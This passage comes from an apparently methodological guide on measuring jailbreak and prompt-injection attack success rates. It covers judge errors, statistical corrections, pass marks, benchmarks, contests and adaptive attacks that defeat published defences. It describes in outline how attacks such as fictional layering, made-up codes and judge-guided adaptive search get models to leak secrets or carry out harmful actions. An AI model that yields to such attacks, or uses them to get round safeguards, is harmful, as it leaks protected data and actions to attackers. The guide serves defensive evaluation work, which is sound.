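String matching checks whether a reply contains particular text, as garak's rule for leaked system prompts does. It typically errs by ignoring context. With the refusal list, every reply without a listed phrase counted as a success, including the translations. Brokman and colleagues found the opposite mistake in Giskard, where a rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal. The target had said it was willing to produce unethical content, but the rule recorded the attack as a failure.

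A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort replies into harmful and harmless. It is fast enough for large runs, but it often applies the standard from its training examples to replies that need a different one. A classifier trained to recognise bomb-making instructions would label a reply harmless even if it revealed an assistant's £20 refund limit. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the classifier found no successes for DeepInception, an attack that hides requests in layers of fiction, while the language model found a 37.3% success rate. Nobody labelled those replies by hand, so either judge could be wrong.

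A language model used as a judge reads the reply alongside written criteria, which can name the exact secret to look for. It has particular trouble with replies that both refuse and comply. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, the target refused and then gave the forbidden information. PyRIT's judge marked the attack as a failure on the grounds that any refusal meant failure. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested this by adding a sentence of refusal to the start of harmful replies that three small language models had correctly flagged. The models changed their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the classifier published with HarmBench. The percentages for two of the three models are rough because those models had correctly flagged only 16 and 47 replies. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that minor changes with no effect on whether a reply was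 safe increased a judge's miss rate on harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points.

A language model judge may also give different verdicts on the same reply. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, open-source evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied, and borderline replies could pass in one run and fail in the next.

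### Precision, sensitivity and specificity

Suppose the shop collects 900 replies to attacks on its refund limit, and a person reads all of them to check the judge's verdicts.

| | Limit leaked | Limit not leaked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reports success | 204 | 66 | 270 |
| Judge reports failure | 36 | 594 | 630 |
| Total | 240 | 660 | 900 |

Precision is the share of reported successes that are real, here 204 out of 270, or 76%. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of real successes that the judge finds, here 204 out of 240, or 85%. Specificity is the share of failed attacks that the judge correctly reports as failures, here 594 out of 660, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the false-positive rate. The shop would report an attack success rate (ASR) of 30%, although the true rate is about 27%.

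Precision depends on how often the attack works as well as on the judge. If the shop repairs the assistant and only 2% of attempts succeed, 900 tries will contain 18 leaks. The same judge will flag about 15 of them, along with 88 replies that leak nothing. Its precision falls to about 15%, and the reported ASR is 11.5% when the true rate is 2%.

Gao compared the HarmBench classifier and the three language models on 596 replies that people had already labelled. About 45% were real successes. The other figures below follow from Gao's published rates.

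| Judge | Reported ASR | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 84% | 97% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 81% | 65% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 94% | 17% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 89% | 6% | 99% |

Depending on the judge, the measured success rate for the same replies ranged from 3% to 53%. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision of the four judges but missed more than four-fifths of the successful attacks, so precision alone isn't enough to choose a judge. Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over language models, but these results don't support that as a general rule, because the language models were small and Gao didn't tune their instructions. The replies also came from a set built to validate the HarmBench classifier, which favoured it in the comparison.

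### Two audits of judges

In the second half of 2024, Brokman and colleagues tested the judges inside four scanners: garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval, a test suite for models that write code. They ran about 5,000 prompts against four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. All four scanners made notable errors, and garak had the highest error rate in detecting successful attacks, which reached 37%. One garak rule missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon.

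The study rated PyRIT's judges the most reliable, but its evidence for that ranking is weak. For the same 20 PyRIT prompts, it lists a margin of error of 0.1% with one target model and 22.7% with another. One mistake in 20 replies would be a 5% error, so some of the smallest figures are probably unit errors.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the study used garak 0.9.0.14 and a development version of PyRIT 0.2.2, and both tools have changed greatly since. The 37% figure is not an estimate for garak 0.17.1, and a team choosing a scanner today needs error rates for the version it will install.

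*A Coin Flip for Safety*, first released in March 2026, is a much larger audit with 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with five methods, then tested four judges trained specifically to recognise harm. For the main comparison, they used equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. On replies to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Gao found that the same classifier was right 90% of the time.

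How the researchers chose replies explains much of this gap. People labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This saved a lot of money, because one attack made up to 10,000 tries per request and most replies were refusals. But it also removed the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, while keeping the harmless replies that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged and that similar judges might well flag too. The audit is therefore harder for a judge than ordinary use. It also can't show how many successful attacks StrongREJECT missed, since nobody labelled the replies it hadn't flagged.

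Different definitions of harm may also explain some of the gap. The labellers counted replies as harmful even when they complied only partially, with heavy caveats, or gave instructions that wouldn't work in practice. A judge with a narrower definition of harm would score badly on those replies even if it applied its own definition perfectly.

The paper also contradicts itself on how many replies were harmful. It gives 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, so either the percentages or the counts are swapped. The paper also reports that the number of replies fell with each step up the harm scale, which suggests that only 22% were harmful. If so, 78% of the successes that StrongREJECT reported in this sample were false. If the counts are swapped instead, 22% of them were false. The ICML 2026 abstract repeats the total but doesn't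 resolve the contradiction.

Despite these problems, the audit gives good reason not to rely on a judge's published accuracy when the target or the attacks are new. Using several judges isn't a dependable remedy, because for some kinds of request the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

### Correcting the success rate

If the shop knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true success rate. Reported successes come from two sources: real successes that the judge finds, and failed attacks that it wrongly flags. If θ is the true rate, the expected result is

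reported ASR = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (reported ASR + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. For the shop, the correction gives (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75, or about 27%.

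The correction can raise or lower the reported ASR. With this judge, the reported ASR is too high on average if the true rate is below 40%, because there are many failed attacks to flag by mistake. Above 40%, the judge misses more successes than it falsely reports, so the reported ASR is too low on average. If the judge flags fewer than 10% of the replies, the formula gives a negative number, which the shop should treat as zero.

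Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. This removes the false successes but doesn't add back the missed ones. It works well for the HarmBench classifier, lowering the estimate from 53% to 44% when the true rate was 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it leaves the estimate at about 8%. Gao acknowledges that the method doesn't fix low sensitivity.

A corrected rate has a wider margin of error than people might expect, because the judge's error rates are also estimates. If the shop measured those error rates on 100 known leaks and 100 replies known to leak nothing, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 34% for the true rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the labels, so unlimited extra attacks would narrow the interval only to about 19% to 32%. Most teams will need more than about 200 labels to get an interval less than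 ten points wide. Lee and colleagues give an example that achieves this with about 200, but the corrected rate in it is zero, and their method cuts off the part of the interval below zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable with a poor judge, one whose sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the denominator is about 0.05, so a one-percentage-point error in the reported ASR becomes an error of about 19 points in the corrected rate.

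A result of zero is especially hard to interpret. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for agents that handle transactions found only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and reported no defects in one test. If a judge has a one-in-five chance of detecting each leak, it has an 11% chance of missing all ten leaks in a set of ten.

### False alarms in repeated tries

Even a low false-positive rate can make a best-of-k result misleading. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and the target never does anything wrong. After 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With the shop's judge, which has a false-positive rate of 10%, the chance reaches 65% after only ten tries.

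A judge's mistakes aren't independent. A target that always gives the same refusal will probably get the same verdict every time, while varied or incoherent replies give the judge more chances to make a mistake. When *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tried each unchanged request 100 times, the trained classifier counted 80% of the requests as successful jailbreaks. One of the researchers read replies and informally estimated the figure at about 42%, without written criteria.

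Adaptive attacks can make the problem worse. If an attack uses the judge's score to choose its next message, it may end up drawing out replies that fool the judge instead of replies that do harm. The shop should use a different judge for the final count. A person should also confirm at least one flagged reply for each goal before the shop records that goal as broken. The correction formula can't replace this step, because it applies to single replies and not to the best of many.

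### Labelling a sample

The first step is to write down what counts as success before anyone sees the results. In the refund test, an attack might succeed if a customer could learn the real limit from the reply, in any language and in words or figures. The criterion should cover awkward cases. "I can't reveal that I may refund up to £20" counts as a success, even though it looks like a refusal. If the assistant invents a limit of £50, the attack has failed, but a judge that hasn't been given the real limit is likely to count it as a success.

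Next, the shop takes random samples of flagged and unflagged replies that its own assistant gave to the attacks it actually used. Two people should label them independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts. People make some of the same mistakes as software judges. Gao added harmless text to harmful replies, then had two annotators check 80 that judges had wrongly passed. The annotators disagreed on five, all of them harmful, and in two of those an opening refusal had misled one annotator.

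Suppose the shop labels 100 of the 270 flagged replies and finds 76 leaks, then labels 100 of the 630 unflagged replies and finds six. It is tempting to calculate the sensitivity as 76 out of 82, or 93%. This is wrong, because the shop checked more than a third of the flagged replies but less than a sixth of the others. Each sample first has to be scaled up to its group:

- flagged replies: 76% of 270 is about 205 leaks
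- unflagged replies: 6% of 630 is about 38 leaks

This gives a total of 243 leaks, so the sensitivity is 205 out of 243, or 84%. The same method gives a specificity of 90%. The shop doesn't need the correction formula for this run, because 243 out of 900 is already an estimate of the true rate: 27%, plus or minus about four points. The formula is useful for later runs, when the shop wants to reuse the error rates without labelling another 200 replies.

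The unflagged replies are tedious to read, but a check that leaves them out can seriously undercount leaks. Even if the shop read 100 of them and found no leaks, about 3% of all the unflagged replies could still be leaks, or 19 missed successes. A team that expects few leaks should put more of its labelling time into the unflagged replies.

The shop has to measure the judge's error rates again after changing the judge's model or instructions, the target model or the attacks. The old rates apply to a new target only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both targets. Chouldechova and colleagues show that when a judge's error rates differ between two equally vulnerable systems, one will look more vulnerable than the other. If the rates have changed, the shop should correct each run using its own error rates.

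Software can help with part of this work. JudgeZoo, the judge package released with AdversariaLLM, saves teams from setting up published judges themselves. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND that tests whether a judge's verdicts stay the same when formatting, wording or length changes. None of the four judges tested was reliable on every benchmark. But a consistently wrong judge can pass such a test, so teams still need human labels.

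### When the software can check what happened

When an attack aims to trigger an action, such as an unauthorised refund, a rule can replace the language model as judge. The rule checks the payment log for the refund, regardless of what the assistant claims in its reply.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on defences for AI agents with add-on skills, shows why this is safer than interpreting text. It compared equal numbers of reported successes and failures from two judges with records of what the agents had done. One judge was right in 94% of these cases and the other in 98%. In every error, the judge reported that an attack had worked when the required effect hadn't occurred.

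The shop should still record forbidden requests and completed payments as separate results. If the assistant requests a £500 refund and the payment software blocks it, the attack has succeeded against the model but not the application. The rule also has to cover every way the assistant can give money away, such as any gift vouchers it can issue, which a search of the refund records would miss. The shop can check the rule by issuing one forbidden refund and one forbidden voucher in a test copy of the system.

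Leaked secrets in text are harder to detect, but the shop could make this easier by changing the refund limit in the test copy to an unusual amount, such as £23.70, that is unlikely to appear in a reply by accident. A string search will then catch direct leaks with almost no false alarms. The language model has to judge only the remaining replies, such as one that promises a refund of "just under £24".

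## Setting a pass mark and comparing results

Even with a faultless judge, the shop's success rate would change from one run to the next, because the assistant's replies vary. Before it runs the test, the shop has to decide how many leaks it will accept. If it waits for the result, it will be tempted to pick a limit that the assistant meets.

### Five failures in a hundred runs

Suppose the shop sends the quality-assurance message 100 times and releases the new version if the assistant leaks the refund limit at most five times. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the true leak rate is at most 5%. The table assumes independent runs and a judge that makes no mistakes.

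| True leak rate | Chance of passing | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 2% |
| 3% | 92% | 8% |
| 5% | 62% | 38% |
| 8% | 18% | 82% |
| 10% | 6% | 94% |

A version that leaks exactly 5% of the time, which the shop meant to accept, fails about 38% of the time. A version that leaks 10% of the time still passes about 6% of the time. The shop can reduce both errors by doing more runs and setting the limit between the two rates. If it allows at most 21 leaks in 300 runs, it wrongly fails the 5% version about one time in twenty and wrongly passes the 10% version about as often.

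Developers often rerun a failed test in case the failure was a fluke. If the shop allowed two reruns of the 100-run test, the 10% version would have about a 16% chance of passing. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies would make an assistant that never leaks fail the test 94% of the time.

For a more serious fault, the shop may want to claim a rate below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. The shop therefore needs 299 runs without a leak to make the claim with 95% confidence, or 473 runs if it allows one leak. Even a version that leaks only once in a thousand tries has about a 26% chance of failing the 299-run test.

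The shop should also report a range with every rate. For 3 leaks in 50 tries, the usual textbook formula gives a 95% interval from −0.6% to 12.6%, though a leak rate can't be negative. For no leaks in 50 tries, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the shop had proved that the assistant never leaks. The Wilson interval gives about 2% to 16% for the first case and 0% to 7% for the second. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, uses the Wilson interval because many of its rates are close to 0 or 1.

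### What a comparison costs

Showing that one version is better than another takes more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% leak rate and a 10% one, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, the shop needs about 430 runs of each version. With 100 runs of each, it would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Telling 5% from 4% takes about 6,700 runs per version.

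If a provider charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, a try that sends 1,500 tokens and gets 300 back costs 0.9 cents. A judge at the same prices that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100 adds 0.75 cents. The 100-run test then costs $1.65, the 299-run test about $5 and the comparison of two versions about $14. If each try takes ten seconds and the shop runs ten at once, the comparison takes less than 15 minutes. Checking the judge takes longer, with almost seven hours of combined work if two people each review 200 replies at a minute per reply.

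Agents cost far more to test. At the same prices, an agent that calls its model 20 times, with 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per call, costs $1.35 per try. Comparing two versions would cost about $1,160, and would take seven hours if each try lasted five minutes.

All these numbers apply to a single message. After 299 clean runs of the quality-assurance story, the shop knows almost nothing about what happens if a customer asks in French. Repeated tries at the same goal also add little to an estimate for attacks in general, because their results tend to be similar. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues give each goal its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4. The correlation between two tries at the same goal is then 1/(α + β + 1), or about 0.19. With k tries per goal, the effective sample size is the number of runs divided by 1 + (k − 1) × 0.19.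 If the shop tries ten goals 50 times each, its 500 runs are as informative as about 50 runs with a different goal each time.

This penalty applies only if the ten goals stand in for a larger set, so it disappears if the shop has just ten secrets and cares about nothing else. When comparing two versions, the shop should use the same goals for both, so that one doesn't look worse only because it was tested on harder goals.

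### What an attack success rate estimates

More runs can't make a comparison valid if the two results measure different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical example. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old drug survive for three, we can't conclude that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

They treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability, which three choices define:

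- the success criterion, such as whether a customer could learn the real refund limit from the reply
- the distribution of goals, meaning the range of things attackers might want and how often each comes up in the test
- the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker can see and change

The rule for combining several tries into one result also has to be the same. A comparison of two ASRs needs both conceptual coherence, which means it makes sense to compare the probabilities behind them, and measurement validity, which means each ASR measures its own probability accurately.

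Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the Generation Exploitation study to show how the counting rule can mislead. They took 100 harmful requests and 49 combinations of the settings that control a model's randomness, then drew 49 replies to each request under each combination. When they counted one reply per request, Llama 2 13B Chat had an ASR of about 20% under almost all settings. When they counted a request as a success if any of its 49 replies succeeded, the ASR rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries. The original conclusion was that some settings make models more vulnerable. For the 13B model, most of the effect came from the counting rule, although the smaller 7B model's ASR with one reply per request rose more noticeably with randomness.

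Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving both methods the same number of chances. For example, GCG's search produced 500 candidate strings per request, so a fairer comparison could have counted successes among 392 of them. They also want new attacks to beat plain requests repeated the same number of times. In the study that supplied their 160 requests, the best attack on Llama 2 7B, LAA, scored 88%, not far above the 83% for plain requests sent 50 times, though different judges produced the two scores. Most of the other attacks scored below 60%.

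Changing the budget can reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests to one model, and DeepInception succeeded on 32%. The researchers then raised DeepInception's allowance from one reply to five and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The second comparison was still unequal, because the rewriting attack also needs extra calls to the model to revise and check its prompts.

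Some studies use a stricter rule instead. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted an attack prompt as successful only if the judge flagged it in all ten evaluations. This lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single evaluation. The rates didn't fall when the judge's temperature was zero, so the judge's randomness caused the drop. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test set had only ten prompts, and one changed verdict moves the rate by ten points.

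Measurement validity can fail even when two studies count the same way. The 160 requests were supposed to violate model providers' policies, but they include a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two clearly allowed requests. The original study had reported its highest ASR, over 80%, for this category on two OpenAI models. That figure is a poor measure of safety if a helpful answer to many of the questions breaks no rule. Comparing categories is risky anyway, because the requests in one may be easier to get answered than those in another.

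Validity also fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems, even when its overall accuracy is the same. In one of their examples, attacks on two systems really succeed half the time, and the judge correctly labels about 80% of each system's replies. But it makes more false alarms on one system and misses more successes on the other, so the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

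Published studies rarely meet these conditions, because each chooses its own goals, attacks and judge. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to specify the whole process in advance. MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks.

The team started with about 12,000 public test prompts and sent them to 12 models. It kept prompts that had produced at least two unsafe replies, then favoured those that most models had answered safely. Two reviewers chose 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards, such as violent crime and privacy, for a total of 264. The team picked popular open-weight models by download count, with at most one per company in each of two size classes. Eight models completed the test.

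Each model received every prompt in its plain form and again after known jailbreak methods had transformed it, one message at a time and with the same settings. The same judge assessed both sets of replies. The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe replies to plain prompts − share of safe replies under attack

| | Unsafe replies, plain | Unsafe replies, attacked | Gap (points) |
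|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The largest gaps were for hazards where models almost always refuse the plain request, so the attacks had more refusals to overcome. But these figures come from few prompts. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe replies out of 192, from eight models given 24 prompts each.

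The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. A negative gap could mean that a model recognised the jailbreak and refused, that it didn't understand the transformed request, or that the judge didn't understand the reply. The benchmark can't distinguish between these. The contrast between small and large models may also depend partly on how the team tuned the attacks. The team chose the attack versions that worked best on three development models, one of which, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the three small models in the final test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated Qwen's gap.

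The judge is the most serious weakness. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates applied to the benchmark, a model that never gave an unsafe reply would score about 38% unsafe, twice the reported average under attack. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe replies in the benchmark than in the labelled set, and its error rate there is unknown. Attacked replies are also harder to judge than plain ones, according to the paper. A false-alarm rate about eight percentage points higher under attack could by itself produce the whole average gap.

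Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-reply rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough for relative grades. The top grade requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less. Every other grade depends on a model's unsafe rate divided by that of a reference model, and the judge's false alarms can distort this ratio. If the reference model actually gives unsafe replies 2% of the time and another model 6%, the ratio is 3 and the second model's grade is "Poor". A judge that finds every unsafe reply but also flags 10% of safe ones would report about 12% and 15%, a ratio of 1.3, which earns a "Good".

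The benchmark doesn't cover agents, long conversations or closed models. MLCommons keeps the attacks secret so that developers can't train their models against them, so only approved reviewers can check the details. The gap was 19.8 points in the earlier version 0.5, but the models, prompts, attacks and judge have all changed since, so the newer, lower figure doesn't show that models have improved.

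The shop could copy the paired design by asking for the refund limit both plainly and with each attack. But it shouldn't use the gap between the two leak rates as its pass mark, because an assistant that leaks the limit 30% of the time with or without an attack has a gap of zero.

### When one success is enough

A low average success rate isn't enough when a single success does all the harm, as when a secret leaks. A version that leaks 1% of the time will almost always pass the 100-run test, but an attacker who sends the message 299 times has a 95% chance of getting the limit. The shop's figure of 299 clean runs comes from the same calculation. In general, n clean runs can't rule out that an attacker will succeed within n tries.

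If the shop wants to be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of success, it has to show that the leak rate is below about 0.05%. That takes about 5,800 clean runs, or roughly $96 per message at the prices assumed above. For large sets of goals, Feng and colleagues offer an estimate that needs fewer runs. They fit α to the results of a small number of tries per goal, then use it to predict what share of goals will remain unbroken after more tries. If 60% of goals break within 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 84% should break within 1,000. When they used 100 tries to predict the results of 1,000, the average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler method had an average error of 12.04 points. The predicted share of broken goals will be too high if some goals are impossible, or if the successes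 include the judge's false alarms.

An attacker can also vary the method. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested an attack that teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the harmful request in that code. They tried 36 versions of it on 100 requests. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the average version succeeded on 2.7% of the requests and the best on 17%, but at least one version succeeded on 43% of them. They argue that defenders should look at the last figure, which they call union coverage. It shows what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it doesn't show that varying the attack helped, because each request was also tried 36 times. If every try had a 2.7% chance of success, 36 tries would succeed at least once on about 63% of the requests. Repeating the best version 36 times on each request would show how much the other versions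 add.

Worst-case figures are harder to use as pass marks because they depend on how hard the tester tried. They can only rise with more tries, so a team can improve its result by testing less. They also exaggerate chance results. If 100 goals all have a true success rate of 5% and the shop tries each one ten times, there is a 69% chance that at least one will show a rate of 30% or more. The shop should retest its worst goals with fresh tries before believing their rates.

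The average is still the better measure for harm that builds up with ordinary use and for detecting when a new version is worse than the last. For secrets and deliberate attacks, the shop should set its limit for a stated number of tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends plotting success against the number of tries, so that readers can choose the number that matches their own attackers.

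When the attacker wants money, the shop can also estimate the cost of a success. Suppose the assistant issues a forbidden £500 refund once in 10,000 tries, and each try costs the attacker one cent. The assistant would almost certainly pass the 299-run test, but a success costs only $100 on average, so the attack is profitable. If the shop closes any account after 20 suspicious messages, 10,000 tries need 500 accounts. At $2 per account, that adds $1,000, which makes the attack cost more than it pays, although the assistant is no better at resisting it. This protection fails once someone finds a better attack, because with a message that works one time in ten, the attacker would probably need only one account.

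## Keeping the set of attacks current

Passing a test shows only that a system resisted the attacks in that test. The shop's assistant may resist every attack that worked last year and still fail against one published this week. Conventional scanners get new checks through template feeds. Maintainers of AI red-teaming tools get new attacks from research papers, people paid to find them, and software that writes attacks during the test.

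### From a paper to a working module

To add a published attack to a tool, an engineer usually reads the paper, rewrites the method for the tool's harness and checks that it still works. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, released February 2026, revised July 2026) describes a system in which language models do this work.

One model, the planner, reads the paper and any code released with it, then writes a specification of the attack's steps, prompts and settings. A second model, the coder, turns this into a module and checks that it runs. A third, the auditor, compares the module with the specification line by line, without running it, and returns it to the coder if anything is missing or different. Once the auditor accepts the module or the rounds of revision run out, the system runs the attack under conditions as close to the paper's as possible and compares the success rate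 with the published one.

The system reproduced 30 attacks, 22 of which had official code, in an average of 28.2 minutes each. For those 22, the new modules had 58% fewer lines than the original repositories, which leaves maintainers less code to repair. The reduction came mainly from a shared library that replaced each project's own code for tasks such as logging and calling models.

The reproduced success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with individual differences ranging from −16 to +20. The reproduced rates were only 0.26 points higher on average because the high and low results largely cancelled out.

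The procedure also favours high results. If an attack falls more than ten points below its published rate, the system sends it to another AI agent for more repairs, but it does nothing about an equally large overshoot. Six attacks got the extra round, which moved their mean gap from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without it, the mean for all 30 would have been about 1.5 points below the published rates. Four attacks remained more than ten points above their published rates. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest overshoot partly to stronger retries, which might be useful to a security team but make it a different attack from the one in the paper. It would be better to investigate large gaps in both directions.

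Closely matching a paper's published score doesn't show that the score was right, either. The system's version of DeepInception scored 42.0%, against a published 41.6%, with GPT-4 as the judge both times. But two other judges, as described earlier, gave very different success rates for DeepInception. If a paper's judge counts harmless replies as successes, a faithful copy of the attack scored by the same judge will also get an inflated success rate.

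The auditor is also unlikely to notice errors in the specification, because it checks the code against the specification and treats the specification as the highest authority. When Fang and colleagues used a different model as the planner, the success rate of one complicated attack fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%. They ran each setting only once, but the results suggest that a bad specification can do more damage than none.

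Even unmaintained research code is useful here. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared modules built from the paper alone with modules built from the paper and its code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. Papers often omit details such as default settings and the exact prompt format.

The system doesn't yet handle attacks that need access to a model's internals, such as GCG, or attacks that use images.

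### Attacks that people are paid to find

A bug bounty can supply attacks that no paper has described. 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, runs a bounty for attacks on AI systems and turns some submissions into probes for its scanner, which it built on garak. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the open-source release came with 179 probes from the community and six from the bounty. Customers of the paid edition get nearly 500 more, based on techniques the team hasn't yet disclosed.

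The bounty needs funding, and withholding an attack gives model developers time to respond. Mozilla also promises to move more probes into the free version as it discloses them. But most of the newest probes are in the paid edition, so a clean result from the free scanner is weak evidence that a model resists recent attacks.

Contests produce attacks in larger numbers. The AI security company Gray Swan runs the Arena, a platform where people compete for prizes by attacking AI models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most of the 41 scenarios, software checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action,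 so the results depended less on a judge's reading of the reply.

These rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the conversation their attack would enter and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers often wouldn't have this information. Participants also chose their own targets, and a few skilled people had a large effect on the results.

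Gray Swan built a benchmark from 2,679 of the contest's successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. Models from the contest are therefore tested on attacks chosen because they had already worked against them. None of the attacks were chosen for working against a newer model, so it will probably score better even if it is no more secure.

Contests also need a steady supply of skilled attackers. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gray Swan redesigned the Arena in October and opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing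 to do it. The new Arena includes training for beginners.

### Attacks written during the test

Papers and contests supply attacks that worked on other systems. An adaptive attack is developed against the system under test and can succeed far more often. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

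Two of the defences add instructions or markers to help the model keep to the user's task. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so judging errors can't explain the gap.

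The comparison is deliberately unequal. The adaptive attackers had many tries and large computing budgets, because the aim was to test whether a defence could be broken at all. Against defences that filter text, the attacking software also had access to the filter's confidence score, which a customer of the shop wouldn't have. Keeping a defence secret gave only limited protection. Against MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

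Some of the gap must come from the extra tries alone. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect from the benefit of seeing earlier results. It compares an attacker that makes independent tries with one that makes the same number in sequence and sees each result before the next try. Both improved with more tries, but the sequential attacker did better, and its lead grew as the number of tries increased.

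Later measurements of the gap between static and adaptive attacks vary widely. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest static attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%, and on Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 11.5 points. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against MetaSecAlign, MELON and a filter called PIGuard, which were three of the strongest defences in the paper's static tests. Nasr and colleagues had achieved between 71% and 96% against the same three. The underlying models may explain part of the difference, but adaptive attackers also vary in strength, so a low success rate by one attacker doesn't rule out a high rate by another.

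An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist prompt injection, tested its method against a published adaptive attack. For most combinations of model and defence, none of the attack's attempts scored above zero, so the software couldn't tell promising attempts from hopeless ones. A tool that reported only "0% success" would have hidden this problem. The paper concludes that a failed search is no evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks.

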